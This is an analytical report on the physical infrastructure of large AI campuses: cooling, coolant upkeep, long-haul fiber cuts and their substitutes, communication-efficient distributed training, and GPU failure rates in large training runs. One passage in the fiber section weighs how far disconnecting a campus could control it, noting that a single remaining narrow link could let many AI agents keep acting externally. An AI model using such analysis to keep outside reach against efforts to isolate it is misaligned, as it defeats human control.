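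Hot water can cool a chip as long as the chip is hotter still. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) uses a simple formula:

chip temperature = coolant temperature + heat × thermal resistance.

Thermal resistance is how much hotter than the coolant a chip gets for each watt of heat it produces. At 0.035°C per watt, a chip producing 1,000 watts would be 35°C hotter than the coolant, so it would run at 80°C with 45°C water. If its limit is 85°C, it can work normally.

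Cooling with warm water predates Rubin. Huang said the previous generation, Grace Blackwell, also took in water at 45°C. *iDataCool* (2013) describes a computing cluster whose cooling water went above 55°C, hot enough to run a heat-driven chiller.

Whether a campus can do without chillers depends on its climate, because each step between the outside air and the chip adds a few degrees. *A GPU Spatial Processing System for CHIME* (2020) measured these increases in a Canadian radio telescope's computer system. The liquid left the dry cooler up to about 3°C warmer than the outside air, and the heat exchanger added another 8.7°C. With the same temperature differences, a campus could supply 45°C water when the outside air was below about 33°C (92°F). The telescope's racks used only 7 kilowatts each, so an AI campus would need much larger equipment to match those figures.

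Huang's claim is therefore plausible for most or all of the year in Ireland or Scandinavia, but less so in West Texas, where summer afternoons often exceed 37°C. An operator there could buy larger dry coolers, keep some chillers or compute less on hot afternoons. If heat output fell by half, the temperature differences would also shrink by about half, and the same equipment could work with outside air at about 39°C.

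Where chillers are still necessary, they use much less electricity with warm water. With an evaporator at 40°C and a condenser at 50°C, a chiller can in theory move up to 31 units of heat per unit of electricity, compared with about 8 otherwise. Real machines would not gain that much, but a campus that generates its own power could probably run with fewer turbines.

Some equipment also needs cooler air. Davis and Bizo estimated in 2023 that cold plates usually capture 70% to 80% of a server's heat. Air would have to carry away the rest, roughly 20 to 30 MW at one Abilene building. Newer racks may send more heat into the liquid, but people, batteries and switchgear cannot work in a room as hot as the cooling water.

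The case for keeping chillers rests mainly on this equipment and on hot weather. BTW Media notes that operators will still need heat-rejection equipment for reliability and extreme conditions. The Star's *Data center cooling-related stocks drop after Nvidia CEO Huang's comments* (2026) reports that Barclays analysts thought the comments "rather dramatic at first glance" but told investors not to take them lightly. Chiller makers have an interest in the outcome. Barclays estimates that Johnson Controls gets a low-double-digit percentage of its sales from data centers.

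Both sides could be right about different campuses. Nvidia's claim is about its racks, while a campus has to cool everything in its buildings in the worst weather it expects.

Warm water also leaves less time before chips overheat when a pump fails. With 45°C water, the chip in the example is 5°C below its limit, so heating at 2.5°C a second, it reaches the limit in two seconds. With 20°C water it would take 12. ASHRAE lists the effect of water temperature on this time as an open research question. A campus that replaces chillers with warm-water cooling may therefore need better protection for its pumps.

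### Cold from gas pipelines

Gas-powered campuses have another possible source of cooling. Pipelines carry gas at high pressure, and regulating stations reduce that pressure before the gas reaches customers, usually with a valve that wastes the energy. A turboexpander instead uses the expanding gas to turn a turbine and make electricity. The gas becomes very cold as it expands, and a data center can use that cold to remove heat from its computers.

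The energy company Anax Power has installed a 500-kilowatt turboexpander at a natural gas station in Johnsonburg, Pennsylvania. It powers an off-grid data center, whose heat keeps the gas from getting cold enough to damage equipment downstream, according to Pennsylvania Business Report's *Anax Power, partners pair natural gas turboexpander with off-grid data center*. The amounts of electricity and cooling match fairly well because the energy taken from the gas as electricity returns to it as heat from the computers.

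A large campus cannot get nearly enough cooling from expanding the gas it burns. Burning a kilogram of natural gas releases about 50 megajoules (MJ) of heat. A power plant with 40% efficiency turns that into 20 MJ of electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat in the data center. Expanding the same kilogram before burning it might provide 0.1 to 0.2 MJ of cooling, depending on the pressure drop, which is at most 1% of what the campus needs.

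A turboexpander could provide more cooling on a pipeline that also carries gas for many other customers. An analysis published by POWER found more than 3,500 suitable regulating stations in the United States. But Abilene's computing load is about 1,600 times the capacity of Johnsonburg's machine, so this method looks useful for small data centers beside pipelines and of little help to the largest AI campuses.

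### What wears out over years

Liquid loops need clean coolant with the right chemistry. Davis found that operators increasingly use PG25, a mixture of 75% water and 25% propylene glycol, with additives that limit corrosion and bacterial growth. Pure water carries heat better but picks up metal and other contaminants more easily. According to an ASHRAE bulletin described by StorageReview, slow changes in the mixture can alter the flow, make heat exchangers less effective and upset a CDU's controls.

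Technicians can catch most of these problems with regular tests. Schedules vary by manufacturer, but technicians typically sample coolant every few months, change filters as they clog and inspect chillers at least once a year. Pump seals and bearings often last several years, and compressors can run for a decade or more before a major overhaul. Operators can stock seals, filters and concentrated additives. Large chillers and compressors are harder to stock, and they often take months to arrive because manufacturers build them to order.

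Refrigerant leaks slowly through joints and seals. If chillers contain 0.25 kilograms of refrigerant per kilowatt of cooling, a plant that could handle Abilene's 824 MW would hold about 206 metric tons. At a leak rate of 2% a year, it would lose about 4 tons annually, so a few truckloads of refrigerant could replace a decade of leaks.

The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020 is reducing the US supply of hydrofluorocarbons, which many chillers use. Production and imports must fall by 85% from their baseline by 2036. Owners can keep running existing chillers and can still buy refrigerant that other companies have recovered and cleaned. The main effects are likely to be higher prices and a gradual move to new refrigerants, some of which work in old machines only after modification.

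Davis and Bizo estimate that a small leak of non-conductive coolant may take hours or days to cause problems, while a large one can stop the flow in seconds. Water that leaks inside a server can destroy it immediately. *Smart IoT-Based Leak Forecasting and Detection for Energy-Efficient Liquid Cooling* (2025) found that temperature is a poor early warning for small leaks because the surrounding equipment warms slowly. Coolant pressure and humidity change sooner, and the paper's experimental system could forecast some leaks two hours ahead.

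Most faults that can stop computing within seconds or minutes are failures of pumps, pipes, controls or whole groups of chillers. If suppliers refused to deliver new refrigerant, coolant or compressor parts, the effects would be much slower. A campus would lose its spare cooling first and then some computing on hot afternoons, probably over several years.

A refusal to supply equipment could have a much faster effect after an accident. CyrusOne and RadiusDC both brought in temporary cooling equipment to recover. If nobody would supply temporary equipment, and the broken part was a compressor that takes months to build, the campus could lose the affected computing for months.

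## What stops working when the long-haul fiber is cut?

Cutting a campus's long-haul fiber, the optical cable that carries data between cities or distant campuses, mainly disrupts what its computers can do for outside users and has much less effect on whether they run. A campus is unlikely to lose every link for long, because large campuses buy several routes and crews repair most cuts within a day.

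### From the campus to the next city

At the campus, routers pass outgoing data to transponders, which turn it into pulses of laser light. Each transponder uses a slightly different wavelength, so many of them can share one strand of glass. A strand can carry 96 or more wavelengths at 100 to 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s) each, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. At 400 Gb/s each, 96 wavelengths carry about 38 terabits per second. A link normally uses two strands, one for each direction, and a cable may hold hundreds of strands.

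The light fades as it travels, so the route needs an amplifier roughly every 80 to 100 kilometers, or about a dozen over 700 miles (1,130 kilometers). The amplifiers sit in small huts, which usually have batteries and a generator in case the local electricity fails. A campus with its own power therefore still relies on the public grid in places hundreds of miles away. If a blackout outlasted the huts' batteries and fuel, the campus could lose its link while all its computers were still running. After Hurricane Helene, the climate archive in Asheville lost its network provider as well as its cooling water.

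Telecommunications carriers own many of these routes. A campus operator can rent a wavelength from a carrier, rent a whole fiber strand and attach its own equipment, or lay its own cable.

### Several routes, and the places where they meet

The standard protection against a cut is a second route. In a ring network, traffic can switch to the other side of the ring in under 50 milliseconds. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures in a Modern Data Center*, a 2019 study of Facebook's systems, describes operators rerouting traffic over other links after a cut, which may add delay. It also notes that cuts can disconnect whole data centers from the network unless operators plan carefully for them.

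The British carrier RETN says customers now expect at least four backup routes for long-distance traffic, on physically different paths (Computertrends, *AI boom už zdražuje i síťovou infrastrukturu*, 2026).

A rough calculation shows how much the extra routes help. InformIT's *Fiber Cable Failure Impacts, Survivability Principles, and Measures of Survivability* quotes a 1994 estimate of 4.39 cuts a year for every 1,000 miles of cable. A 700-mile route would then suffer about three cuts a year. *Transition-Aware Routing in Hybrid Hollow-Core/Single-Mode Fiber Networks* (2026) assumes a 12-hour repair, which would put the route out of service for 37 hours a year, or 0.42% of the time. If n such routes fail independently, the fraction of time when all of them are down is

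0.0042ⁿ.

By that estimate, two routes would both be down for about nine minutes a year, and three would all be down for about two seconds. The cut rate is old, and the 2026 paper uses a more cautious rate, roughly three times higher. At that rate, two routes would both be down for about an hour and a half a year.

The assumption that cuts are independent matters more than the exact rate. ValizadehAslani, Phatarpekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *ASCEND* that circuits that look separate on a network diagram may run through the same conduit, so one incident can disable them all. If the two 700-mile routes shared seven miles of trench, cuts to that stretch alone would disconnect the campus for about 22 minutes a year at the 1994 rate, more than twice as long as overlapping independent cuts would.

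Operators can buy a third route only where one exists. Developers often choose remote sites for their land and energy, but RETN notes that such places often lack fiber. A town may have good local fiber but no regional line with enough capacity to connect it to the national network, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Fiber Seen as Critical Infrastructure for AI-Driven Data Center Expansion* (2026). In the West Texas gas fields, it may therefore be easier to run a campus without the power grid than to get four separate fiber routes to it.

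### Who cuts the cables, and how long repairs take

Digging accidents are the best-documented cause of damage. The Common Ground Alliance, a North American group that works to protect buried lines, collected 221,717 damage reports for 2025. Telecom and cable-television lines accounted for 51% of them, according to Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Underground Utility Damage Worsened in 2025*. The industry's own crews caused 30% of that damage, and work on water lines caused 22%. Across all types of buried line, the most common known cause, at 22.3%, was digging without notifying the center that arranges for utilities to mark their lines.

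These figures include damage to the small cables that serve individual homes, so they don't measure how often long-haul routes fail. They also miss some incidents. The Fiber Broadband Association's *Securing the Investment* (2026) describes telecom and fiber companies as historically among the worst at submitting damage reports to the database.

*ARROW*, a research project that used Facebook's failure records, found that half of long-haul fiber cuts last more than nine hours and a tenth last more than a day.

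Much of that time goes into finding the break, reaching it and joining the glass. A technician needs 10 to 15 minutes to strip, clean and fuse a single strand, according to JEC's *Understanding Fiber Network Outages and Restoration Efforts*. JEC gives 2.5 to 4 hours for a 96-strand cable and 5 to 10 hours or more for a 288-strand cable. One person joining 96 strands one at a time would need at least 16 hours, so the shorter times imply several technicians, or machines that fuse many strands at once.

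If there is a spare path, traffic can return before the cut fiber is repaired, but amplifiers can take tens of minutes to adjust when operators move wavelengths to another fiber. The method in *ARROW* fills unused wavelengths with optical noise to keep the amplifiers' load steady, which cut restoration time to eight seconds on a testbed.

Fiber is scarce, though a repair does not need much cable. The research firm TrendForce forecast in October that supply would fall 180 million fiber-kilometers short of demand in 2026, when demand would be 577 million. (A kilometer of cable with 100 strands counts as 100 fiber-kilometers.) Manufacturers' stocks have fallen from four months' supply in 2024 to one month's, and TrendForce expects the shortage to last until at least 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *GLW, VZ, COHR In Focus As AI Fiber Shortage Drives Prices Higher* (2026). TrendForce emphasizes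 demand from AI data centers, while the American Ceramic Society attributes higher prices mainly to military drones that trail a fiber behind them.

Repairs use little cable, so a carrier with a few reels in its depot could keep making them for a long time. The fiber shortage mainly delays new routes. In May, large buyers were waiting 20 weeks for cable and smaller ones up to a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers require 36 times more fiber* (2026). Replacing equipment at the ends of a route and in the huts along it could be a greater problem. RETN says deliveries of optical network equipment used to take about three months and now take 12 to 15 months. If an amplifier failed and the carrier had no spare, the route could be down for far longer than it takes to splice a cable.

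### Training inside one campus

A training job that fits inside one campus depends very little on outside connections. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes each Fairwater data center as a single cluster, in a design that can connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The GPUs exchange data at 800 Gb/s over cables within the site. A long-haul fiber cut therefore has no direct effect on the job, though a faulty cable or switch on site can interrupt it.

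The training data can be on site too. Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a token of English takes up about four bytes. A training set of 30 trillion tokens would take up about 120 terabytes, which fits on a few shelves of drives. Video takes far more space, but an operator can copy it to the campus before the job starts.

Some jobs would stop anyway because of how their operators set them up. If the software checks a login server in another city, or the only engineers who can restart the job work remotely, the next routine interruption could halt it. The campus also couldn't send backup copies of a job's progress elsewhere. Any part of training in which the model practices on live websites would fail immediately. An operator can avoid most of these problems by keeping the necessary servers and a few engineers on site.

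### Training across distant campuses

Long-haul fiber matters much more when one training job spans several campuses. Microsoft has connected its Wisconsin campus to another near Atlanta, roughly 700 miles away, so that they can work as one system, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Microsoft says it did this because large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space at a single site.

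Microsoft added more than 120,000 fiber miles in a year for this network. Fiber miles count each strand separately, so one 700-mile cable with 172 strands would provide just over 120,000. Some of the cable is new, and the rest is repurposed cable that Microsoft already owned, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* reports that the network does not carry general cloud traffic.

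In conventional data-parallel training, each campus has its own copy of the model and works on different data. After every step, the campuses average the changes they have calculated, and none can start the next step until the exchange is complete. If the link fails, the whole job stalls, even though every GPU still works. Staff could restart the job at one campus from its last saved state, but it would run with fewer GPUs.

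The exchanges are large. A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers it adjusts during training), stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1 TB. Sending it takes a fifth of a second over one fully equipped strand at 38 Tb/s, 20 seconds at 400 Gb/s, and about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second (Mb/s). A partial loss of capacity can therefore slow this kind of training severely. If cuts left the campuses with a single 400 Gb/s wavelength, a step that used to take 10 seconds might take 30.

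DiLoCo, a family of methods that began at Google DeepMind, greatly reduces this traffic. Each campus trains by itself for H steps. It then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it had when the round began, and the campuses average these differences. A second optimizer uses the average to update the shared model, which then goes back to every campus. If N is the number of parameters, b the bits sent for each and s the seconds per step, two campuses need an average of about

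N × b ÷ (H × s)

bits per second in each direction. With a trillion parameters, 16 bits and 10-second steps, exchanging everything at every step takes 1.6 Tb/s. With H = 24 and 4 bits, it takes 17 Gb/s. With H = 500, it takes 0.8 Gb/s.

The basic method still sends the whole model in one burst. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a version that sends one part of the model at a time while training continues and uses fewer bits for each number. This version reached similar quality with about a hundredth of the bandwidth on models with billions of parameters. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports stronger compression, with 35 megabytes sent per exchange for a one-billion-parameter model. Sending each exchange in parts reduced the peak to 12 megabytes, with almost no change in the final result.

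These versions still make every campus wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system without that requirement, in which groups of chips called learners train separately and a central program, the syncer, combines updates from whichever learners it can reach. In a simulation with a five-billion-parameter model, eight data centers and one-second steps, conventional training needed 198 Gb/s to keep its chips computing 95% of the time, while the new method needed 0.84 Gb/s.

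The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread across the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the links provided 2 to 5 Gb/s and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. It calls the comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large conventional run would arrange much more bandwidth in advance. The result still shows that ordinary links between data centers can support this method for a model of that size.

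If a cut isolates one of eight learners, the other seven can continue. The isolated learner can also keep training on its own copy of the model, and if the link soon returns, the syncer can use that work. After a long separation, the learner has to replace its copy with a recent one from another learner. A campus isolated for a day could therefore run at full power and contribute almost nothing to the shared model.

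It is less clear how well this works for the largest models. The main quality comparisons went up to nine billion parameters, while Microsoft describes large jobs as having trillions. Less frequent synchronization also needs more testing at that scale. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) reported that communication took only 6.9% of training time with 500 steps between exchanges, but its model had 1.1 billion parameters. Compression also has a limit. Douillard and colleagues found that 4-bit updates worked about as well as 16-bit ones, while 2-bit updates raised the model's error on held-out data by 32%.

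### Serving users

A campus that runs AI models to answer the public's questions can no longer do so when its last fiber link fails. The GPUs stay on, but no requests reach them. Users may notice little if the company can redirect the traffic to spare computers elsewhere. If its other campuses are already busy, users will get slower answers or none.

Text needs little bandwidth. Sending one million tokens a second, at four bytes each, takes 32 Mb/s and supports 20,000 simultaneous answers at 50 tokens a second. Overhead can make the figure much larger, because services often send answers a few words at a time and each message carries addressing and encryption data. If every token traveled in its own 200-byte message, the same traffic would need 1.6 Gb/s. Putting more tokens in each message would reduce that overhead.

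Even a very large campus could send its text through one wavelength. Abilene's eight buildings would hold about 400,000 GPUs if each building matched Epoch AI's estimate for the first. If each GPU produced 1,000 tokens a second (an invented figure), their combined output would be about 13 Gb/s before overhead. Images and video need much more capacity. Twenty thousand video streams at 5 Mb/s each need 100 Gb/s, about 3,000 times as much as the same number of text answers.

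A campus that loses three of its four routes may therefore serve text almost normally while its cross-campus training slows to a crawl.

### Agents that act on outside systems

An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses actions, such as running code or filling in a web form, and uses the result of each to choose the next. An agent whose model runs on an isolated campus cannot use outside websites, read new email, place orders or change software on another company's servers. Agents that work on files and test machines inside the campus can continue.

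A sudden cut can leave tasks half finished. If an agent sends a payment and the link fails before the confirmation arrives, the campus has no record of whether the payment went through, and a second attempt after the repair could pay the bill twice. Well-designed systems give each transaction a unique number so the bank can reject duplicates.

Agents need little bandwidth if they work with text. An agent that reads 20 kilobytes every 10 seconds uses an average of 16 kilobits a second, so 10,000 of them would use 160 megabits a second. If they loaded full 2-megabyte web pages instead, they would need 16 gigabits a second. A narrow backup link could keep many agents working if the operator chose which data to send.

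### Satellites, microwaves and trucks

Wireless links can replace some of what fiber does. A satellite terminal typically provides roughly 100 to a few hundred Mb/s. A microwave link between two towers can often carry 1 to 10 Gb/s, but the towers must be in sight of each other, usually within about 50 kilometers (30 miles). A carrier might need only one or two such links to get around a single cut and reach working fiber, but it would need more than 20 in a row to replace a whole 700-mile route.

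| Task | Data | 100 Mb/s link | 10 Gb/s link | 400 Gb/s link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters | 1 TB | 22 hours | 13 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Copy 30 trillion tokens of training text | 120 TB | 111 days | 27 hours | 40 minutes |
| Send a million text tokens a second | 32 Mb/s before overhead | Enough if messages are grouped | Enough | Enough |
| Train a 5-billion-parameter model conventionally at eight sites | 198 Gb/s | Too slow | Too slow | Enough |
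| Train the same model with Decoupled DiLoCo | 0.84 Gb/s | Too slow | Enough | Enough |
| Train a trillion-parameter model at two sites, with H = 24, 4 bits and 10-second steps | 17 Gb/s | Too slow | Too slow | Enough |

A satellite link could therefore keep a text service partly running and let engineers log in from elsewhere. It could not support cross-campus training of the largest models. Even with H = 500, each exchange for the trillion-parameter model would take 11 hours at 100 Mb/s, with less than an hour and a half of training between exchanges. A good microwave link could keep up with that schedule, if training works well with so few exchanges.

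A hundred satellite terminals may not provide a hundred times the bandwidth of one, because terminals in the same area share the satellite's capacity. Heavy rain also weakens many satellite and microwave signals. Delay is a smaller problem for most work. A geostationary satellite is about 36,000 kilometers up, so a request and its reply take roughly half a second. That delay is annoying in a conversation but hardly matters to an agent that spends minutes on a task. The delay is much shorter with satellites in low orbit.

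For data that isn't urgent, a vehicle may be better than either. A car carrying forty 25 TB drives on a 10-hour journey averages 222 Gb/s. The car could bring new training data to an isolated campus, and a single drive could carry a finished trillion-parameter model out.

Anyone who hopes to control a campus by disconnecting it would also have to cut these substitutes. Cutting the fiber alone would end most cross-campus training, but one remaining 100 Mb/s link could in principle carry three million tokens of text a second, enough for a great many agents to keep acting on the outside world.

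## How often do GPUs and other parts fail in large training runs?

A training job on 16,000 to 32,000 GPUs stops unexpectedly about once every three hours, usually because of a hardware fault. These stops happen while power, cooling and fiber are all working, so every large campus faces them. Software normally restarts the job within minutes, sometimes on the same machines that failed. Far less is known about how many of the faults require a new part.

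### Interruptions, failures and failure rates

An interruption is any event that stops a training job, whether or not a part has to be replaced. *TrainMover* (2024) separates planned interruptions, such as scheduled maintenance, from unexpected ones, such as a GPU fault that crashes the job. A hard failure, such as a GPU that its server still can't detect after a reboot, needs physical repair or replacement. A soft failure, such as a network link that drops for a second and leaves the training software hanging, clears with a restart or reset.

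The mean time between failures is total operating time divided by the number of failures. The annualized failure rate is the number of failures divided by device-years of operation. If 1,000 GPUs run for six months and 20 fail, the rate is 20 failures ÷ 500 GPU-years, or 4% a year, and the mean time between failures is 25 GPU-years. That does not mean a GPU lasts 25 years, because the figure comes from young machines and failure rates can rise as parts age.

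Large jobs fail often because most of them are synchronous: the GPUs take each step together, so one failed GPU can stop all the others. If each of N devices fails independently, with a mean time between failures of M, the whole job has a mean time between failures of

M ÷ N.

Even if each GPU failed only once in ten years, a job on 10,000 of them would stop about every 9 hours, and a job on 100,000 would stop about every 53 minutes.

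Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues tested this rule in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), using 11 months of records from two Meta clusters with about 24,000 A100 GPUs in total. The rule fitted well for jobs on more than 32 GPUs. Hardware failures affected only 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of the computing time, because large jobs are rare and fail much more often.

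The larger cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and the smaller had 2.34, where a server-day is one eight-GPU server running for one day. From the higher rate, the study projects a failure every 1.8 hours for a job on 16,384 GPUs and every 14 minutes for one on 131,072. It also gives 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, a figure that other papers often repeat. That figure is inconsistent with the higher failure rate, which implies about 29 hours between failures for 1,024 GPUs. An interval of 7.9 hours would match a job of nearly 4,000 GPUs.

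The failure rate on the larger cluster also varied within a year, from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, so the rate in a bad month can be several times the average. A driver bug was the main cause of failures in late 2023, and faulty network links on a handful of servers caused a spike in the summer of 2024. New health checks also raised the count by exposing problems that had probably existed before.

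### Meta's Llama 3 run

The usual baseline is a 54-day period in which Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions, 47 planned and 419 unexpected. The unexpected ones came about every 3.1 hours. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, or about one every four hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the run as having a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that is the interval for all 466 interruptions, including planned maintenance.

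Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions, and HBM caused 72. The paper lists the share for faulty GPUs as 30.1%, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. Its total for all GPU problems, 58.7%, seems to include the same mistake, since the counts add up to 64%. Network switches and cables caused only 35 interruptions, and power supplies and solid-state drives caused three each.

The run used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days, or about 2,424 GPU-years. Faulty GPUs and HBM together caused 220 interruptions, or about 9 per 100 GPU-years. The share of GPUs that died each year was probably lower than 9%, because some of the 220 were probably memory errors that a restart cleared, and one bad GPU can interrupt a job several times before anyone removes it.

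The job still made progress more than 90% of the time, so the average interruption took up less than 17 minutes. Only three interruptions needed significant manual intervention. For the rest, automation found the faulty server, excluded it and restarted the job from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the job's state), but it could not repair the server.

### What changed by 2026

Meta has since published figures for a job about twice as large, on roughly 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. With eight GPUs per server, Llama 3's rate was about 3.8, so the new job was interrupted about 40% less often per server. Because it was larger, it was still interrupted about every two and a half hours. Its effective training time was 95% to 97%, so each interruption lost only five to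 eight minutes.

The mix of causes also changed. The table converts both sets of counts into events per 100 GPU-years, again with eight GPUs per server.

| Cause | Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 2026 job, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU computation | 6.1 | 0.8 |
| HBM | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| PCIe devices | Negligible | 1.9 |
| Software bugs | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Network switches and cables | 1.4 | 0.6 |
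| Silent data corruption | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Solid-state drives | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| System cooling | None listed | 0.03 |
| All unexpected interruptions | 17.3 | 10.5 |

HBM is now the largest cause of interruptions, at 22.9%, even though its rate fell by about a fifth. The rate for faulty GPU computation fell by almost nine-tenths, and that cause now accounts for 7.4% of interruptions. Meta credits fixes for specific faults and a policy of quickly isolating malfunctioning GPUs. Together, the two causes fell from about 9 events per 100 GPU-years to about 3.

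Failures in PCIe, which connects a server's processor to devices such as GPUs and drives, became a much bigger problem. Some of these failures came from a firmware bug that locked solid-state drives into read-only mode. An operator without the update that fixes such a bug could mistake a software fault for worn-out drives.

Cooling caused two of the 678 interruptions, or 0.3%. That fits a well-run site on ordinary days, but the count is unlikely to capture rare outages like the one that stopped CME, and one such outage can halt a whole building for hours. Heat can also slow a job without interrupting it. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1% to 2% over the day as the GPUs slowed slightly in the midday heat.

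Older jobs were much less reliable. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) cites more than 40 interruptions in two weeks when Meta trained its OPT model on 992 A100 GPUs. That is about 23 per 1,000 server-days, ten times the 2026 rate. The same survey reports one or two GPU failures a week for BLOOM, an openly released model trained on 384 GPUs. Large jobs have become more reliable for their size, but they have grown so much that they still stop several times a day.

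### Every 18 minutes, or every 50?

Salpekar and colleagues measured 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. At that rate, the 12,500 servers needed for 100,000 GPUs would have about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes. They estimate that a job of that size would fail every 18 minutes, which does not follow from the measured rate.

The 18-minute interval may come from older data, since the rate of 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days on Meta's larger research cluster would give almost exactly that result. Alternatively, a job that spans several buildings may fail more often per server because it depends on more network equipment. Llama 3's failure rate gives an interval of about 30 minutes, and Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a separate estimate of 30 minutes for a cluster of this size.

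Recovery gets slower as jobs grow. Staff or software must find the fault, assign a replacement server, reconnect all the GPUs and load the last checkpoint. In Meta's tests, setting up the connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart took several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. Recovery took up to 10 minutes in all.

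If a job fails every 18 minutes and spends 10 of them recovering, it makes progress for the other 8, or 44% of the time. If it fails every 50 minutes and recovery still takes 10, it makes progress 80% of the time.

Jobs also lose the work they did since the last checkpoint. For a long, high-priority job, Kokolis and colleagues approximate effective training time as

(1 − (u + t/2) ÷ M) ÷ (1 + w/t).

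Here M is the job's mean time between failures, u is the restart time, t is the time between checkpoints, and w is how long training pauses to save a checkpoint. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, hence the t/2. The best interval, roughly √(2wM), balances the work lost to failures against the time spent saving.

At their projected rate of one failure every 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs, with a five-minute restart, a job that takes five minutes to save should save every 33 minutes, and its effective training time is about 70%. If a save takes 20 seconds, the job should save every eight or nine minutes, and its effective training time rises to 88%. Faster saves can therefore recover a lot of lost computing without more reliable parts. Wan and colleagues report a method that saves after every step and slows training by less than 1%, partly by keeping copies in the memory of other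 servers.

### Restarting one replica at a time

Meta's 2026 paper proposes restarting only the part of the job that failed. Meta tested the method on about 98,000 H100 GPUs, divided into 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs. Each replica has its own copy of the model, as in data-parallel training across campuses.

When a GPU fails, the other 11 replicas wait for a 60-second timeout, drop the replica containing that GPU and repeat the interrupted step. They keep training while the failed replica restarts with a substitute server and copies the current model from healthy replicas. In its first step back, the restarted replica contributes zeros instead of training results but receives the same combined update as the others, so all 12 copies match again.

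Suppose there is one failure every 18 minutes. Repairing the replica still takes 10 minutes, but the whole job stalls for only three of them. For the other seven it runs at 11/12 of its full speed, which gives an effective training time of

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%.

The paper prints 11/18 in place of 11/12, but that would give 68%, so it is evidently a misprint.

The estimate of a three-minute stall is less certain. In the test, the job stalled for about three minutes when a replica failed and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined. The team traced 90 seconds of the first delay to two causes, fixed a bug behind one and devised a solution for the other, but had not yet repeated the test at full scale. The estimate seems to assume that both fixes work. Without the fixes, effective training time would be about 72%. With both fixes and a failure only every 50 minutes, it would be about 93%.

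One of the two delays came from the system Meta uses to smooth the sudden drop in power demand when 98,000 GPUs stop together. It added 45 seconds to the stall. This kind of control matters on a campus with its own generators.

When a replica is missing, some training steps use less data, which could make the model worse. Meta tested this on 256 GPUs and found no distinguishable difference in the finished models, even when it removed three replicas at once. It is reasonable to expect the same at full scale, but nobody has trained two models at that scale to compare them.

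### ByteDance's 38,236 failures

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, manages its training jobs with a system called ByteRobust. Wan and colleagues report up to 97% effective training time for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, and 38,236 explicit failures (those with a clear error message or similar sign) over a three-month period. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) cites that failure count and Llama 3's 419 interruptions as evidence of the scale of the problem.

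But the 38,236 failures occurred across ByteDance's whole platform, which ran 778,135 training jobs in that period. If all those failures had hit the 9,600-GPU job, it would have failed every three and a half minutes and would have had to recover in about six seconds each time to reach 97%.

Many of the platform's incidents were not caused by broken parts. There were 6,095 cases of overloaded processors, 5,567 of exhausted processor memory and 2,755 of full disks, compared with 188 GPU memory errors and 47 disk faults. The largest group, almost 20,000 errors from Nvidia's CUDA software, could include both programming mistakes and faulty GPUs.

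The 9,600-GPU job had 175 recorded incidents, 20 of which were restarts staff made to change the code or data. The other 155 amount to about 1.4 per 1,000 server-days, the lowest rate among these large jobs. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because ByteDance counted only incidents that the system resolved automatically.

### How many failures need a new part?

The reported share of soft failures depends heavily on the study and how it counts them. In 19 ByteDance jobs that each used at least 9,600 GPUs, restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites another study, of 256 GPUs, in which restarting the training software could resolve 73%.

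The ByteDance figure probably underestimates soft failures, because ByteDance's system tries a simple restart mainly when tests find nothing wrong. If a check points to one machine, the system removes that machine first, even if a reset would have fixed it. Such removals resolved another 32.5% of failures, and going back to an earlier version of the code resolved 9.2%.

When a job hangs and the cause is unclear, ByteDance may deliberately remove a whole group of eight servers even though only one or two are faulty. This idles a few healthy servers but gets thousands of others working again sooner. A count of removed machines therefore greatly overstates the number of broken ones.

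Network links have many more soft failures, or brief dropouts, than hard ones. Borrill reproduces an industry slide of uncertain origin that gives assumed, not measured, figures for optical transceivers, the devices that connect fibers to switches or servers. The assumed averages are 10 million hours between hard failures and 300,000 hours between dropouts, or about 33 dropouts for every dead transceiver.

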